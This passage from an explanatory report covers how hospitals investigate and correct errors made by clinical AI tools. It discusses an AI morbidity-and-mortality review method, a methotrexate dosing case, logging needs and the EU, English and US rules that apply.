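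The hospital can reduce the risk of stale corrections by recording when each correction was made and the facts it was based on, such as "no more fluids: heart failure, kidney results normal at 18:00". When new kidney results arrive, somebody can check whether the correction still applies. Chen and colleagues call for oversight that updates corrections this way, but nobody has yet shown that it makes later decisions safer.

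### Keep, restrict or pause?

Correcting an error for one patient doesn't fix the tool for everyone else. While the hospital investigates, it has to decide whether staff can keep using the tool. Joyce and colleagues recommend settling this before the tool goes live, with safety thresholds that trigger a pause and a substitute way of working while the tool is off.

Pausing the software can also lead to deaths. In the earlier example, the alert was better than no software as long as its sensitivity stayed above 60%, even when nurses took the lack of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong. Below that level, a pause makes sense, provided the hospital tells the nurses and they go back to checking patients themselves.

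Restricting the software may be enough if the fault affects only one kind of case. For example, if it makes mistakes with one group of drugs, the hospital can stop it from advising on those drugs and keep using it for others. The hospital should also search its records for other patients who received the same bad advice, since the patient whose case was discovered may not have been the first.

### Reviewing a single case

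To find out why the error happened, the hospital can adapt the morbidity and mortality conference, in which surgeons reconstruct a death or complication without looking for someone to blame. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose a version for AI tools that clinicians use, covering near misses as well as injuries. Their version includes consumer chatbots that staff use for patient care without approval, but not chatbots that patients consult by themselves.

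A review begins when a clinician's report, an audit or routine monitoring reveals an error. The person reporting it fills in an intake form with 12 fields, including the system's input and output, what a safe output would have been, and what harm could have followed. The safe output field is especially useful for omissions, because the reporter has to write down the missing step.

The hospital preserves the evidence before anyone changes the software or deletes the logs. Investigators add technical details where they can, and a group including clinicians, informatics staff and safety staff discusses the case. The review ends with a corrective action, a named owner, a deadline and a plan to check whether the action worked.

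Mui and colleagues want reviewers to consider how the tool, its user and the surrounding workflow may have contributed to an error, instead of choosing between blaming the machine and blaming the clinician. They call this tool-in-loop attribution. If a nurse accepts bad advice from the software at three in the morning, reviewers would ask why the software gave it, how the screen presented it, and whether the nurse had time to check it.

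They then give the event four labels. In one of the paper's examples, a 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks a new doctor to renew her methotrexate. Patients with this disease normally take the drug once a week. Records from her previous clinic list 10 mg but no frequency, and her pill bottle is marked "daily". The AI tool recommends a daily refill with routine monitoring, which would give her seven times the weekly dose.

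| Label | What it describes | Methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that exposed the weakness | The outside record gives no frequency and the bottle says "daily" |
| Mechanism | How the AI or the workflow produced the risk | The model defers to the bottle and does not recognise a well-known dosing hazard |
| Clinical pathway | How care was or could be affected | The doctor could prescribe a dose that causes severe poisoning |
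| Corrective action | What the institution will change | An automatic check on how often the patient takes the drug, and a pharmacist's review of risky refills |

The paper also proposes verifying the patient's medication history, warning when outside records of a high-risk drug are incomplete, and monitoring similar refills. The automatic check is probably the most dependable of these measures, because it would stop a daily prescription whether the mistake came from the AI, the doctor or the bottle's label. But someone would have to be responsible for that rule, as with the thousands of rules at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

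None of the proposed actions deals with the bottle. Somebody printed "daily" on it before the AI was involved, and the same pharmacy may have given other patients the same instruction. Reviewers who set out to study AI can overlook a mistake that began elsewhere, so they should trace the error back beyond the system's input.

It is also only a hypothesis that the model "deferred to the bottle," which implies that it would have done better without the sentence about the bottle. If the hospital has saved the exact input, it can test this by removing that sentence and running the case several times. If the model still recommends a daily dose, the bottle was not the cause, and a warning about conflicting records would not fix the problem.

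### Do reviewers agree on the labels?

Two clinicians independently labelled five such cases and agreed on all 20 labels, but this is weak evidence that the method is reliable. The raters' initials, SB and PM, match those of two of the paper's authors, Sanjay Basu and Paulius Mui, who both worked on its methodology. People who helped write the categories are likely to apply them the same way. The labels are also phrases rather than choices from a fixed list, and the paper doesn't explain how similar two phrases had to be to count as agreement.

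Even with impartial raters, 20 agreements out of 20 would be compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 86%, or possibly lower, because the labels come from only five cases. Those cases were also easier than most real ones. Mui and colleagues produced them by giving short written scenarios to language models, and each case contains a textbook error, such as an antibiotic that interacts dangerously with a blood thinner. Reviewers of real cases often must decide whether there was an error, and the ten raters in Chen and colleagues' pilot agreed poorly about that.

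In a fairer test, several hospitals would receive the same real cases, with incomplete records, and people who did not design the method would label the cases. Mui and colleagues accept that the method needs such testing. They also expect reviews to overlook near misses in which nobody realises that AI was involved, so a hospital should review cases from its samples of silent failures as well as those reported by staff.

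### What the hospital has to record

Reviewers can reconstruct a harm pathway only if the hospital has kept evidence from each step. The list below draws on the fields Mui and colleagues propose and on the gaps found in earlier cases.

| Step | What to record |
|---|---|
| Input | The data or prompt the system received, where each item came from, and what was missing or out of date |
| System | The version, settings, threshold and any built-in instructions in force at the time |
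| Output | The exact text, score or alert with its time, including scores too low to trigger an alert |
| Reading | What the screen showed, who saw it, and what that person says she took it to mean |
| Decision | Her own judgment before the advice, if she recorded one, and what she accepted, changed or rejected |
| Action | Orders, calls, acknowledgements and cancellations, with their times |
| Outcome | What happened to the patient, and how somebody discovered the error |

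The hospital needs the original output because it may be unable to reproduce it. A language model can answer the same question differently an hour later, and the vendor may have updated the model without telling anyone. The hospital also needs the low scores to investigate missed patients.

The hardest thing to recover is how the user interpreted the output. No log contains this, and people's memories soon change to fit what they have learned since. Someone should ask the user, such as a nurse, within a day or two, before she hears the result of the review.

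Mui and colleagues divide the work to avoid discouraging staff from reporting errors. Frontline staff describe what happened, and investigators look up another ten items, such as the software version and whether staff were using the tool for its approved purpose. If a log no longer exists or the vendor won't reveal the version, investigators continue the review and treat the missing information as a problem to fix.

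Logs also have to last long enough for someone to notice the error. The Department of Veterans Affairs keeps its detailed logs for 30 days, which would usually be long enough for a false alert but not for a missed fracture that is discovered months later.

### Local reviews, databases and regulators' reports

A hospital that reviews its own cases can see more of the pathway than anyone else and can change the workflow the next day, but it sees few cases. If a fault injures one patient in 50,000, a hospital that uses the software for 10,000 patients a year would see one injury every five years, and its reviewers might put it down to bad luck. A hundred such hospitals would together see 20 injuries a year.

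| | Local review | Incident database | Reports to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source | Staff, logs and patient records | Mostly journalism | Manufacturers and hospitals |
| Steps it can reconstruct | All of them, if the hospital kept records | Those that became public | Mainly the device fault and the injury |
| Most useful for | Finding and fixing a cause | Comparing failures across sectors | Finding a faulty product at many sites |
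| Likely to miss | Rare faults, and errors nobody links to AI | Failures that reporters never hear of | Near misses, and software that is not a medical device |

Registries can combine some of these advantages. Joyce and colleagues describe one run by the American College of Radiology, which automatically collects results from certain AI tools at participating organisations and reports back to each of them. It can detect trends faster than a single hospital could. Because it collects routine results as well as accidents, it could also help provide the denominator that incident reports lack. However, it won't show why a radiologist accepted a wrong result. Shared labels like those of Mui and colleagues could provide that information if reviewers in different hospitals applied them consistently.

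Hospitals may be reluctant to share cases that could be used against them in court. Joyce and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider liability protection for hospitals that share safety information. In the United States, material from a review may already qualify for confidentiality if the hospital conducts the review within a recognised patient safety system.

Confidentiality probably makes staff more candid, but it also keeps information from the people harmed. The Arkansas agency found the errors in its home care software only because a lawsuit forced it to look. A hospital could reasonably protect what staff say in the meeting while telling the patient what happened and publishing the anonymised case, including the software's name and version.

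### The EU AI Act

European law will require some of this work for high-risk systems. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers, who are usually the developers, to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Article 14 requires that systems be designed so people can oversee them and can disregard or override an output.

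Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days. For medical devices, which have separate reporting rules, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

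Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline of 2 August, and postponed the bulk of the high-risk obligations, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, the new dates are:

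- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act
- 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product safety laws listed in Annex I

The National Law Review gives law enforcement, education and employment as examples of the first group and medical devices as an example of the second. A welfare model like Amsterdam's would probably have to comply by December 2027, and the invented hospital's alert would have until August 2028 if it counts as a medical device. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little effect before those dates. The European Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

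Article 27 is the closest the Act comes to requiring a map of use. Public bodies that deploy most kinds of Annex III system must describe the process they will use the system in, the people it could affect and the harm it could do them. A hospital alert that is high-risk only because it is a medical device falls outside this article. Its provider must anticipate how nurses will use it, and the hospital must monitor it, but nobody has to find out what nurses on a particular ward do with it.

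The Act also leaves gaps after an error. It defines a serious incident as one that led to harm, so if a pharmacist had stopped the methotrexate, Article 73 would not have required anyone to report the error. The ability to override an output is also a low standard for correction. A "reject" button would give a doctor that ability, yet in Chen and colleagues' experiment a bare rejection left three quarters of the errors in place.

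### England's clinical safety standards

England already requires both the makers of health software and the organisations that deploy it to manage its risks. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes two mandatory standards published under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy the software and covers the risks of both installing and using it. NHS England names clinical decision support among the systems the standards cover.

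NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to keep a hazard log that tracks each hazard from detection to monitoring, with dated changes. The supplier's documents must be good enough for a hospital to base its own risk assessment on them. For example, if the supplier's log lists "alert arrives late", the hospital can ask what a late alert would mean on a ward with one nurse at night.

Of the rules discussed here, DCB0160 comes closest to requiring a hospital to map how staff use a system. But a hospital could probably satisfy it with a workshop and a well-kept document, without watching anyone respond to an alert or measuring how often staff do. The standards also cover only health and care, so they would not apply to a benefits office or a school's gun detector.

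Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) argues that the standards, last substantively updated in 2018, suit predictable software with fixed logic but not models that change or behave inconsistently. This is a fair criticism of any safety case that relies on a single round of testing, but it applies less to problems that arise in use, such as dashboards that nobody reads and rules that nobody is responsible for. These cause the same trouble whether or not the software learns, and a risk assessment under DCB0160 could find them.

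The standards may soon change. A consultation on them closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. HTN, which covers health technology, reports that the consultation asked whether other risk management standards should replace them. NHS England is reviewing the standards partly because developers now update software in short cycles, and because data sharing between organisations could create new ways for patients to come to harm. If a clinic's record omits how often a patient takes a drug, as in the methotrexate case, the gap can cause errors in another organisation's software, and this hazard may be missing from both organisations' hazard logs.

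### US rules on decision support software

In the United States, the first question is whether the software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency's guidance explains how it interprets the exemption. Broadly, to qualify, the software must advise health professionals rather than patients, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the recommendations themselves.

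That last condition concerns whether the software lets professionals review its reasons. It doesn't require anyone to check whether they do, or whether doing so helps them. The physicians who used CORA could read the passages behind each answer, and passages that seemed to support a wrong answer helped to mislead them. A tool like CORA could meet the condition and still lead its users into error.

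If the software is exempt, the FDA's rules don't require its maker or the hospital to map how people use it. If it is a device, the manufacturer must manage its risks, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries it may have caused, but they needn't report near misses. Joyce and colleagues add that the rules are unclear about large language models and about how hospital-built tools compare with commercial ones. Software that only writes notes often falls outside the FDA's authority, although a note that leaves out an allergy can harm a patient just as bad advice can.

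American hospitals can fill some of these gaps through their contracts. Joyce and colleagues advise them to require vendors to announce any version change that may affect safety, and to agree on a process for investigating problems together. Hospitals could also ask for access to the logs and for notice when another customer finds a serious fault. They have the most leverage before they sign, so they should decide by then which records a review would need.
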